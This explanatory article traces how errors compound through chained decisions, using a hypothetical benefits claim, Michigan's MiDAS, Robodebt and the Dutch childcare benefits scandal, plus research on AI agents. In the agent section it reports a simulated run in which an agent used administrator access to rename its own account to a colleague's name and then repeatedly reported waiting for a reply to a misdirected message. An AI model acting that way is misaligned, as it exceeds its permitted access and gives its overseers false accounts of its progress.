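# How errors compound when AI systems act across sequential decision stages

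## What does it mean for errors to compound across stages?

Public bodies and companies often make decisions in stages, with each stage using the output of the one before. For example, a computer picks out a case, someone investigates it, a penalty follows, and another office collects the money. Compounding refers to the ways such a chain can make errors worse. More stages leave more room for new errors, later stages build on the results of earlier ones, and the harm tends to grow towards the end of the chain. Well-known examples include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts from averaged income, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Researchers now study the same pattern in AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own.

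### One claim, four stages

Colin, a hypothetical roofer, works for seven weeks of a thirteen-week quarter at $910 a week and finds no work for the other six. For those six weeks he claims unemployment benefit of $300 a week and truthfully reports that he earned nothing. Two years later the benefits agency installs a program that compares old claims with employers' wage records.

The chain starts with a flag, an automated mark that a case needs attention. The employer's record gives only Colin's total earnings for the quarter, $6,370. The program has no weekly payroll data, so it divides the total by thirteen, assigns him $490 of earnings in every week, and registers a mismatch in the six weeks for which he reported none. His flag is a false positive, a flag on a case where nothing is wrong. The opposite mistake, a false negative, occurs when the program fails to flag someone the agency overpaid.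 At this stage, Colin doesn't know about the flag and has lost nothing.

How much to trust such a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which something is wrong. Suppose the agency paid 10,000 people and overpaid 200 of them, a base rate of 2%. The program catches 150 of the 200 and wrongly flags one in twenty of the other 9,800. Its list then holds 150 real overpayments and 490 people like Colin, who owed nothing. The list's precision, the share of flagged cases in which something is wrong, is about 23%. An official who has heard only that the program cleared 95% of the people who owed nothing will trust the list far too much.

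The next stage is investigation. At the hand-off, where one stage passes its output to the next, investigators receive the mismatch in Colin's case but not the arithmetic behind it. The agency posts a questionnaire to his old online account and gives him ten days to answer. He has been back at work for two years and has no reason to log in. The caseworker therefore opens a file that contains a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire, with no sign that the weekly figure is an average. Colin loses the chance to settle the matter with a few payslips, the easiest correction he could make at any point.

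At the sanction stage, the agency takes Colin's silence as confirmation. It records fraud and demands $7,200, four times the $1,800 he received. The caseworker had at least seen a question, but the official who signs the demand sees a finding. Her letter goes to his former address, and the thirty-day appeal period expires. Colin still doesn't know any of this, but he has now lost his ordinary right of appeal and his record as an honest claimant.

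A collections office that has a name, a sum and a due date enforces the debt. It takes Colin's tax refund and then part of his wages, which is how he finds out. To put things right, he must persuade the agency to hear a late appeal, find old payslips, recover the money already taken, and clear a fraud record that an employer's background check may already have turned up. Reversibility means how far someone can undo the effects of a decision, how much effort and money that takes, and who has the power to do it. The mistake in Colin's case remained $490 a week that he never earned, but its effects became less reversible at every hand-off.

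Most of this example comes from a real case. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, the program Michigan used to look for unemployment fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS averaged quarterly earnings over weeks when people hadn't worked, posted questionnaires with a ten-day limit to dormant accounts, and treated a missing answer as fraud. The state then demanded up to four times the benefits and seized tax refunds and wages. Colin had a caseworker, but no human took part in Michigan's findings. When reviewers later checked more than 22,000 of them, they found no fraud in 93%, which means precision was about 7% among cases that had already been through the questionnaire.

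A chain like Colin's can be described formally as a pipeline, which *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) defines as an ordered set of decision functions. Stage t computes a result fₜ from the case, x, and some or all of the earlier results, and a rule gₜ then either sends the case onward or ends the process. In what the paper calls a filtering pipeline, only positive decisions go forward, as when a job interview precedes a hiring decision. A later stage can reject a false positive, but it can't rescue a false negative because it never receives it. For example, Bower and colleagues point out that if the first stage interviews only one or two people from a minority, the second can hire at most those one or two.

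The formula assumes that every stage receives x. Under that assumption, any of the three later stages could have removed the error in Colin's case. In his chain, however, x drops out after the first hand-off, and the collections office works only from earlier results.

### Accumulation, propagation and escalation

The word "snowballing" is used for three different processes. Accumulation means that each added step is another chance to make a new error. An agency that retypes a claimant's bank details at four offices has four chances to mistype them. Propagation means that people or systems at later stages treat an early error as fact, as Colin's caseworker does when he reads an averaged $490 as money Colin actually received. Escalation means that the same error does more harm at each later stage. The $490 is a line in a database when Colin's case is flagged, becomes part of a $7,200 debt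 when he is sanctioned, and contributes to unpaid rent once the deductions begin.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a related vocabulary from reliable computing. A "fault" is a candidate cause, an "error" is the resulting deviation in a system's state, and a "failure" is a breach of what the system is supposed to deliver. In Colin's case, the averaging rule is the fault, the false weekly income is the error, and the wrongful penalty is the failure. They also list ways that trouble develops, including repeated exposure, which is accumulation, and contamination and cascade, which are both forms of propagation. Another item on the list is external impact, the consequences that remain after a system has restored its own records. This is close to escalation but not the same, since a harm can grow large and still be reversible.

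It can be hard to tell an inherited mistake from a new one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on long series of data-analysis tasks, defines a "cascade error" as a step that is reasonable given what it inherited, contains no obvious new mistake, and would probably have been right if someone had corrected the inherited result. The step must actually have used the earlier mistake, not just come after it. By this rule, the fraud finding against Colin is propagation, because it disappears when the file contains his real weekly wages. The letter to the wrong address is a new error, because correcting his wages would not have corrected his address.

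Two studies of AI systems have tried to measure the processes separately, with different results. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers, checked its own pipeline, in which early steps sort reviewers' comments and later ones settle disagreements. In one comparison, the late error rate was 16 percentage points higher where the earlier output was imperfect. But the early steps seldom went wrong, so such cases accounted for only 15.73% of the late errors along one path through the pipeline and 3.17% along the other, and most late errors were new. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of AI systems and found contamination in 74 of them, repeated exposure in 38 and cascade in 23. An AI model did the labelling, and the study has no human check on its consistency, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The samples also differ, since *CoCoReviewBench*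 checked a short pipeline with reliable early steps, while Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that had ended badly. Propagation probably matters most where early steps are unreliable and the chain is long.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Using fewer or more accurate steps reduces accumulation. The remedy for propagation is a gate, a check at a hand-off that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it. A gate that reads only that output will tend to approve it, so it also needs the original evidence. A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. An agency can limit escalation by holding back its harsher measures until someone has confirmed the finding and the person concerned has had a real chance to reply.

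Fixing one process can leave the others unchanged. Colin would have been no better off if every office had typed flawlessly. A pause before the wage deductions would have kept his rent paid but left the fraud finding in place. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that returning a failed AI system to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored system would have repeated it.

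Chains also branch. The Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck studied decisions that one agency's computer makes from another agency's data. In *Automated Administrative Chain Decisions & Legal Protection* (2019), she lists propagation to other authorities as the last element of such a decision. If the Social Insurance Bank refuses a parent child benefit, the tax administration's Benefits Office will refuse the supplement that depends on it. Even if a court later quashes the first decision, so that in law it never existed, some of its effects elsewhere may remain. Someone in Colin's position may have to trace a mistake through offices that had no part in making it.

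### When the chain is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools such as files, databases or web services. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a similar working definition, an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates agents' failures as potentially more harmful than a chatbot's because agents act directly, whereas a person decides what to do with a chatbot's text.

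An agent's sequence of actions resembles an institution's chain because each action starts from the results of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, each time treating the question as delivered, much as Colin's caseworker treated the $490 as earned. The account kept its new name after the run ended, and restoring the agent's own state would not have changed it back.

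In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,794 runs of coding agents. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until recovery was no longer possible.

The most obvious difference is speed. The Alex Turner run took 22 minutes, while Colin's case took years. But institutions can now share data quickly too. A single change to a Dutch resident's personal records reaches every affiliated agency within 24 hours, according to an interview with van Eck in Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government*. The number of actions is a clearer difference. Colin's case had four stages, while the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied contain over 63,000 steps in total, about 35 per run, and nobody designed those steps in advance the way an agency designs its procedure.

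Some people affected by these errors can object more easily than others. Colin had a right of appeal, even if the agency's letter never reached him. The colleague who received a stray message from "Alex Turner" has no comparable procedure and may not know that an agent sent it. The person best placed to object is the user who set the agent to work, if that user is watching. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls, the single actions that agents built on its models take, in data from late 2025 and early 2026. Some 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of that size. Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, so the figures don't measure how often a harmless, reversible step supplied the wrong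 input for an irreversible one.

A chain of decisions can fail without advanced software. The automation in these cases ranges from simple data-matching to machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past examples. MiDAS, as far as Gilman can establish, was a rudimentary set of rules that searched for discrepancies between records. Robodebt also matched records and averaged income. The Dutch system had machine-learning elements that tried to predict what sort of person would commit fraud. A matching rule is wrong in the same way for everyone with irregular earnings, and anyone who can read the rule can find the flaw. A learned score flags people because they resemble others in old data, which gives a claimant much less to argue with. In either case, the investigator receives a flagged name, and whether the error goes further depends on what the investigator does with it.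 Mike Zajko, who has studied the Dutch experience as part of a longer history of welfare surveillance, argues that the problems people attribute to AI in public administration more often have historical precedents than arise from new technology.

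## How did Robodebt turn a faulty calculation into enforced debts?

Australia's Robodebt scheme began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and relied on averaging until November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

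Human Services had compared welfare records with tax records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission describes an older procedure in which compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If the mismatch remained, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay information before the department could raise a debt. Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the work officers did after it.

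### From a mismatch to a letter

The tax office gave Human Services each employer's figure for a person's earnings, which might cover a whole financial year. A computer compared it with the earnings the person had declared each fortnight. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, this produced 866,857 possible overpayments. The government planned to act on all of them, which would have taken 43 years at the officers' old pace.

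The department therefore stopped selecting the strongest cases. Its planners seem to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. The Royal Commission pointed out that a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and that officers had probably already found most of the money in the files they had reviewed. The remaining cases were less promising, and many shouldn't have been available at all. Australia's voluntary data-matching guidelines call for a decision within 90 days, but Human Services had kept old matches that its own protocol required it to destroy, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

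In the next stage, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online. It used the postal address or online government account on file, which former recipients had often stopped using years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. About 60% of the 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots didn't respond.

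People who did receive the letter often struggled to answer it. Centrelink's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about work up to five years earlier. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. Human Services had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but it now left recipients to find the records without those powers.

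Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to the recipient. An officer previously had to gather evidence of a debt before the department demanded payment, but now the department inferred the debt from the mismatch and the recipient had to disprove it. Replying could make matters worse. Some people logged on, saw their employer's name and a correct total for the year, and confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the department would then spread that total across the whole period, including months when they hadn't worked.

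### One year's wages over 26 fortnights

When someone didn't reply, couldn't produce payslips, or agreed with the employer's total, the department averaged that total over the fortnights in the period, much as Colin's agency did with his quarterly wages.

Suppose Ana earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on a benefit of A$520 a fortnight. She truthfully declares no earnings while on benefit. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight with no reduction (the "free area"), then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the "taper"). Ana is therefore entitled to the full A$520 each fortnight and owes nothing.

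Her employer's record contains only the annual total, A$26,000. Dividing it by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The department then calculates that her benefit should have been A$450 lower each fortnight, which is half of A$900, and multiplies this by her 13 fortnights on benefit to get a debt of A$5,850.

Ben, by contrast, earns A$1,000 a fortnight all year, claims the same benefit for the last 13 fortnights and hides his wages, so he does owe A$5,850.

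| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Actual earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt calculated by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The annual total is the same for both, so no calculation that uses only that total can tell them apart. A few payslips or a bank statement would distinguish them in minutes. The mismatch is a defensible reason to ask Ana a question, but it doesn't prove that she owes money.

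Averaging does no harm when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. It does the most harm to people who move between work and welfare, because it shifts wages from fortnights when they received no benefits into fortnights when they did. The benefit exists for these people, and the Social Security Act 1991 ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income so that they get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing.

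### From a debt notice to a seized tax refund

The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Ana would have seen an amount and a demand for payment, but nothing to show that the department had assigned her A$1,000 of income in fortnights when she was out of work. This made it harder for recipients to spot the mistake, and they were the last check before collection.

Human Services also added a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. That would bring the demand on Ana to A$6,435, about 95% of all the benefit she received. The Royal Commission found that the department could impose this penalty only if it concluded that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. No one seems to have considered what evidence that conclusion required. Internal lawyers apparently assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report something.

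How the department collected a debt depended on whether the person still received benefits. Current recipients had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department began deducting money from their payments, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report. Debt collectors could visit or phone former recipients who didn't arrange repayment, and many first heard of the debt this way. Three collection companies earned A$11.6 million from nearly 300,000 of the debts, The New Daily (2023) reported. The government referred A$955 million in debts to them, and they recovered A$97 million.

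The department could also send a garnishee notice, which orders a third party such as a bank or the tax office to hand over the debtor's money. Computers generated the vast majority of these notices, so the department often seized money without involving an official who might have looked at the file. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). A law passed in late 2016 abolished the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and allowed the department to stop some debtors from leaving the country.

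The department measured the online scheme's performance by the savings it made, according to evidence to a Senate inquiry published by the Parliament of Australia. Ana's false debt counts the same as Ben's real one on that measure, so there was little reward for noticing a mistake.

Some of the harm could not be remedied. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

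### How many of the debts were wrong?

The best direct evidence comes from 2014, before the scheme started, when Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, most of the errors overstated what the person owed. Someone who owed A$300 and received a demand for A$900 counts as an error, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of recipients owed nothing.

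In early 2017, the department reported that about 80% of the letters it had sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics inferred a 20% error rate, but that understated the problem because it treated every debt as proof that the flag was right. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. In those cases, it had "confirmed" the flag with the same tax figure that produced it, so the share of letters that ended in a debt can't be used to measure the flag's precision.

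Human Services relaunched the scheme in February 2017 and required a manual step before any averaging. The share of letter recipients who ended up without a debt then rose to about 48%. The extra human contact is a likely reason, although the mix of cases may also have changed.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission. Newstart and Youth Allowance accounted for 75% of the people affected, he wrote in The Conversation, and only 20% to 40% of those on the two payments had earnings while they received the benefit. For the rest, the correct deduction was zero, so averaging in wages from another part of the year could only create a false debt. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

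Almost all the averaged debts were probably for the wrong amount, but nobody knows how many people owed nothing. The government later refunded about 381,000 people. That total also includes people who did owe a smaller amount, because the refunds covered every averaged debt.

### Why the corrections never reached the rule

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015, Human Services removed the references to averaging from its brief to ministers. After Social Services objected, the brief that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February stated that the plan would need a change in the law.

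That warning was missing from the proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee. The proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Much like Colin's caseworker, ministers who hadn't followed its development saw a conclusion with no sign of how unreliable it was. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, also warned her managers in 2016 that the process didn't gather enough information to calculate a debt properly, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. An anonymous colleague reported that officers were not allowed to check the computer's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, explained the flaw in averaging to the minister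 for human services. The department made the online system easier to use but kept the averaging.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. Several of its members cancelled Robodebts because an average alone can't prove what someone earned. Human Services didn't appeal a ruling on 8 March 2017 that directly raised this issue. It followed the tribunal's directions in that case but kept averaging other recipients' incomes, although the law required the government to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn of them. To appeal, recipients also had to work out what was wrong with a debt that nobody had explained to them.

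Each tribunal ruling corrected only one debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed to address the rule behind the debts, and opened an investigation in early 2017. Officials at Social Services then obtained new advice from one of the in-house lawyers who had written the 2014 opinion. The new advice accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law for this. The officials gave it to the Ombudsman and withheld the 2014 opinion. When his office pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the opinion, explaining that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures. The Royal Commission found this explanation false because the plan had included that opportunity from the start.

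The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. This is true of Ana's debt in a narrow sense, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. Ministers and officials then cited his report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful, so an investigation that might have ended the scheme became one of its main defences, much as an unanswered questionnaire became evidence against Colin.

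Social Services had another chance in August 2018, when the law firm Clayton Utz sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but never had it finalised. In early 2019, the Ombudsman planned to discuss the scheme's legality in a follow-up report, but took the section out after the head of Human Services assured him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

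### The anti-corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal agency that investigates serious corruption among public officials. The agency at first decided to take no action. It reopened the matter after its inspector found a mistake in how its commissioner had managed a conflict of interest, and it published its report on 11 March 2026, according to its *Monthly update* (2026).

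The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the departments prepared the Cabinet submission. Information Age reported that he knew of the 2014 legal advice. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Each official misled others at a hand-off where someone else might have stopped the scheme.

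Four people were cleared of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had alleged that Catherine Halbert, also of Social Services, helped to mislead the Ombudsman, and that Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services, dishonestly failed to give proper legal advice. It had also alleged, among other things, that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, was involved in misleading the Cabinet committee. It had questioned whether Morrison knew that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided finding out.

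Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made to its investigators. The Commission examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and did not reconsider the scheme as a whole, so its decision to clear four people does not show that averaging was justified.

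### How much was the computer's fault?

Robodebt's central mistake, averaging, did not depend on automation. In 2015, before the online system was ready, Human Services ran a version in which staff handled the cases, and the use of averaging still rose sharply. Staff were involved again after February 2017, but the department used averaging in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations over the following three financial years. The software also added new errors to those caused by averaging, a case of accumulation. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

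Adding a person to the process changed little because officers' instructions required them to average income when the recipient hadn't supplied acceptable evidence. Many officers could see the problem, so this was not deference, in which a reviewer accepts an earlier result without judging the case afresh.

Automation let the department apply the bad rule with little staff work. In September 2016, it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers used to review in a year. The expected savings of roughly A$1 billion depended on keeping staff out of the process. Without the software, pursuing Ana over a five-year-old mismatch would hardly have been worth anyone's time.

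Robodebt made income averaging the standard method. Defenders of the scheme argued that averaging was not new, and the Royal Commission accepted that officers had used it before, but only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the person's income was steady. The Commission rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison responds that the anti-corruption findings show his evidence was not untrue. Whether or not officials told him so, an established practice can still be unlawful.

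The rule is most to blame. If it had been lawful, the same software would have sent Ana an annoying letter but no debt. The unlawful rule would still have produced some false debts under the old staffing, though far fewer. The officials who hid or ignored the legal problem are most responsible for how long the scheme lasted. In the Royal Commission's view, it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then, but averaging continued for almost three more years.

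### How averaging ended

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. In March, the government's lawyers advised that averaging couldn't establish the debt. Human Services then recalculated it, hoping to end the case without having to defend the method before a judge, and found that she owed nothing. The department had responded to the tribunal in the same way, by correcting one person's debt and leaving the rule unchanged. But Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, and the department also agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice on averaging itself.

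The department took five months to prepare and deliver that request. The opinion, which arrived on 24 September 2019, was clear that averaged income alone could not show that a debt existed. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, didn't receive it until 29 October. On 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion arrived, he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. Amato's case settled shortly afterwards, and the court declared that such an average could not satisfy a decision-maker that someone owed money.

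## How did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal unfold, stage by stage?

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% for the poorest families and a third for the richest, according to *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal. Parents pay the rest as a "personal contribution". The Benefits Office, then part of the tax administration, paid the money in advance and settled the final amount after the end of the year.

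Paying first and checking later leaves room for fraud as well as honest mistakes. From 2011, politicians pushed the Benefits Office to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew in 2013 with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and kept most of the money. That year the tax administration introduced a computer model that scored applications and set up a team that investigated childcare agencies. Cases could enter the same chain of decisions through either the model or the team, though many accounts of the scandal treat the two as one.

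### The risk classification model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Benefits Office ran its risk classification model every month, just before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. The model gave each pending decision a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that the application contained a mistake. The average score was 0.05 and more than 90% were below 0.2, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, and the number they reviewed depended on how many reviewers were free. There was no fixed threshold for review, so a family could be selected simply because it scored higher than others that month.

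Staff built the model from past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. The software looked for indicators that separated the two groups and gave the better ones more weight. For childcare, the indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A small personal contribution often raised the score considerably. Low-income families pay small contributions because the law reimburses more of their costs.

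Over time, the office also trained the model on the cases it had selected itself, so errors made in review could affect how the model scored later applications. The ministry admits that reviewers wrongly cut benefits when parents didn't send documents or when the office failed to record them properly. If such a case was added to the training data as an "incorrect" application, it would have raised the scores of similar families. Nobody has measured how often this happened, and the office also added some randomly chosen cases, which would have weakened the effect.

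Reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for it. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) confirmed this in its July 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Reviewers couldn't close a case because the reason for its score was trivial, though hiding the score might have kept them from deferring to it. They checked the application against the legal requirements, and a failure on any of them was enough to cut the benefit, even if it had nothing to do with the score.

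### Whom the model selected

The government later compared the applicants whom staff had reviewed with everyone who received the benefit. The results for childcare, from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis of April 2022, cover 2015 to 2019:

| | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
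| Doesn't have Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The analysis attributes part of this gap to the design of the benefit. Poorer families receive the most, so they have the most to repay if something is wrong, but that doesn't justify using nationality. The office removed citizenship from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict mistakes, but the age of a person's citizen service number carried much of the same information. The office's documents describe the number's age as a way to determine how long a person had been in the Netherlands.

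No single indicator could put a family on the reviewers' list. If a listed family had differed on one indicator, such as nationality, it would probably still have been listed, because its other characteristics also raised its score. This makes it hard for any particular parent to show that discrimination led to the review of her file.

### Group investigations

The second way into the chain began with a childcare agency. In 2013, the tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to look for people who organised fraud for others. In childcare, the team often suspected agencies that connected parents with childminders.

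The best-known case, CAF 11, followed warnings from the municipal health service about one agency. Officials visited 20 of its childminders, and the Benefits Office then stopped paying benefits to 235 parents from 1 September 2014, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2018). The ministry conceded that the office had stopped the payments too soon and had informed parents and parliament poorly.

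*Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), a review by Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, the organisation responsible for redress, divides these cases into two phases. Officials first investigated the agency and then assessed each parent's right to the benefit. The error in CAF 11 occurred between the two phases, when officials stopped paying the agency's clients because they suspected the agency, so a parent with perfect paperwork could lose her benefit because of the agency that had found her childminder. In 41 of the 148 other group cases involving benefits, the office stopped payments before it had investigated the recipients.

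Some investigations grouped applicants by nationality. Amnesty describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality that led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants who shared it. Even if the alert was right about every original suspect, at least 97% of those investigated were suspected only because of their nationality.

The model's scores did play some part in some group investigations. In December 2021, the ministry told parliament that these investigations hadn't used the scores. It corrected this four months later in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), because the team that screened fraud reports had received the scores. The accountancy firm PwC then searched for affected investigations. Its results, which parliament received with Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023), include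 six completed ones. In one of these, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them.

The label "CAF" adds to the confusion. According to the team's own account, Beroepseer's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023), the Benefits Office put CAF codes on demands unrelated to the team. The team has an interest in saying so, but the ministry also warns against confusing cases labelled CAF with the team's work.

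### How many families came through each route?

The model selected about 26,000 childcare applications and 67,000 rent benefit applications for review. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the Benefits Office. This share isn't a reliable measure of the model's precision, because a reviewer who cut a benefit over a missing document "confirmed" the flag even if the family was entitled to the full amount. The share of Robodebt letters that ended in a debt has the same weakness. Reviewers didn't simply approve the model's flags, though, since they raised the benefit in nearly 6,000 cases.

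About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected for either benefit have since been officially recognized as victims of the scandal. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 parents whom the tax authority wrongly treated as deliberate frauds, a different group from the model's 26,000 childcare selections. The two victim counts use different definitions, but they suggest that the model selected only about a fifth of the victims. Some of those 5,500 may also have been harmed by another check.

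The number of families in group investigations is less certain. CAF 11 accounts for a few hundred, but in several other cases the government auditor's figures conflict with the Benefits Office's final reports. Many victims probably came through neither route. The office also chose families in simpler ways, such as from a list of people who received especially large benefits, and it rechecked claims after the end of each year.

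### From a request for documents to a stopped benefit

Elena, a hypothetical hotel cleaner, moved to the Netherlands from Portugal two years ago. She is a single mother who earns €15,000 a year, and she is applying for childcare benefit for the first time. The model gives her application a high score, and the Benefits Office holds back her first payment, possibly for several months. If she had already been receiving the benefit and had asked for more, the office would have kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase. In a group investigation, she could have lost the whole payment at once.

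A reviewer then asks her for documents, such as her contract with the nursery and proof that she has paid her contribution. In the Benefits Office's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, staff requested documents in 448. They received no reply or an incomplete one in 221 cases, but sent a reminder in only 71 of those. By law, the office had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before it stopped a benefit. Under some of its procedures, however, it stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder, treating the lack of a reply as an answer, as it had with Colin's questionnaire.

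Parents who replied did not always succeed, because the office sometimes lost their evidence. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which documents were missing often got no explanation, but the office's own study found that 441 of the 448 requests clearly stated what was needed. Both may be true, since the study looked at the first letter and many of the complaints concern what happened after parents answered it.

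In 233 of the 600 cases, staff also added an instruction to "treat differently" to the family's file, which sent every later application or change straight to manual review without a new score. However, reviewers seldom asked for more evidence the second time.

### How €40 becomes €11,520

Suppose Elena gets her benefit after all. Her childcare costs €12,000 a year, and the government pays 96% of that, or €11,520. She pays the remaining €480 at €40 a month, but misses the December payment. The office discovers this when it checks her file.

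A proportionate rule would reimburse 96% of the €11,960 she can account for, which is €11,481.60. Elena would have to repay €38.40.

Until the end of 2019, the Benefits Office instead read the law as all-or-nothing. A parent who hadn't paid the full cost of childcare had no right to any benefit for that year. A missing signature on the contract could have the same result. Elena's entitlement falls to zero, and she has to repay all €11,520, more than nine months of her income.

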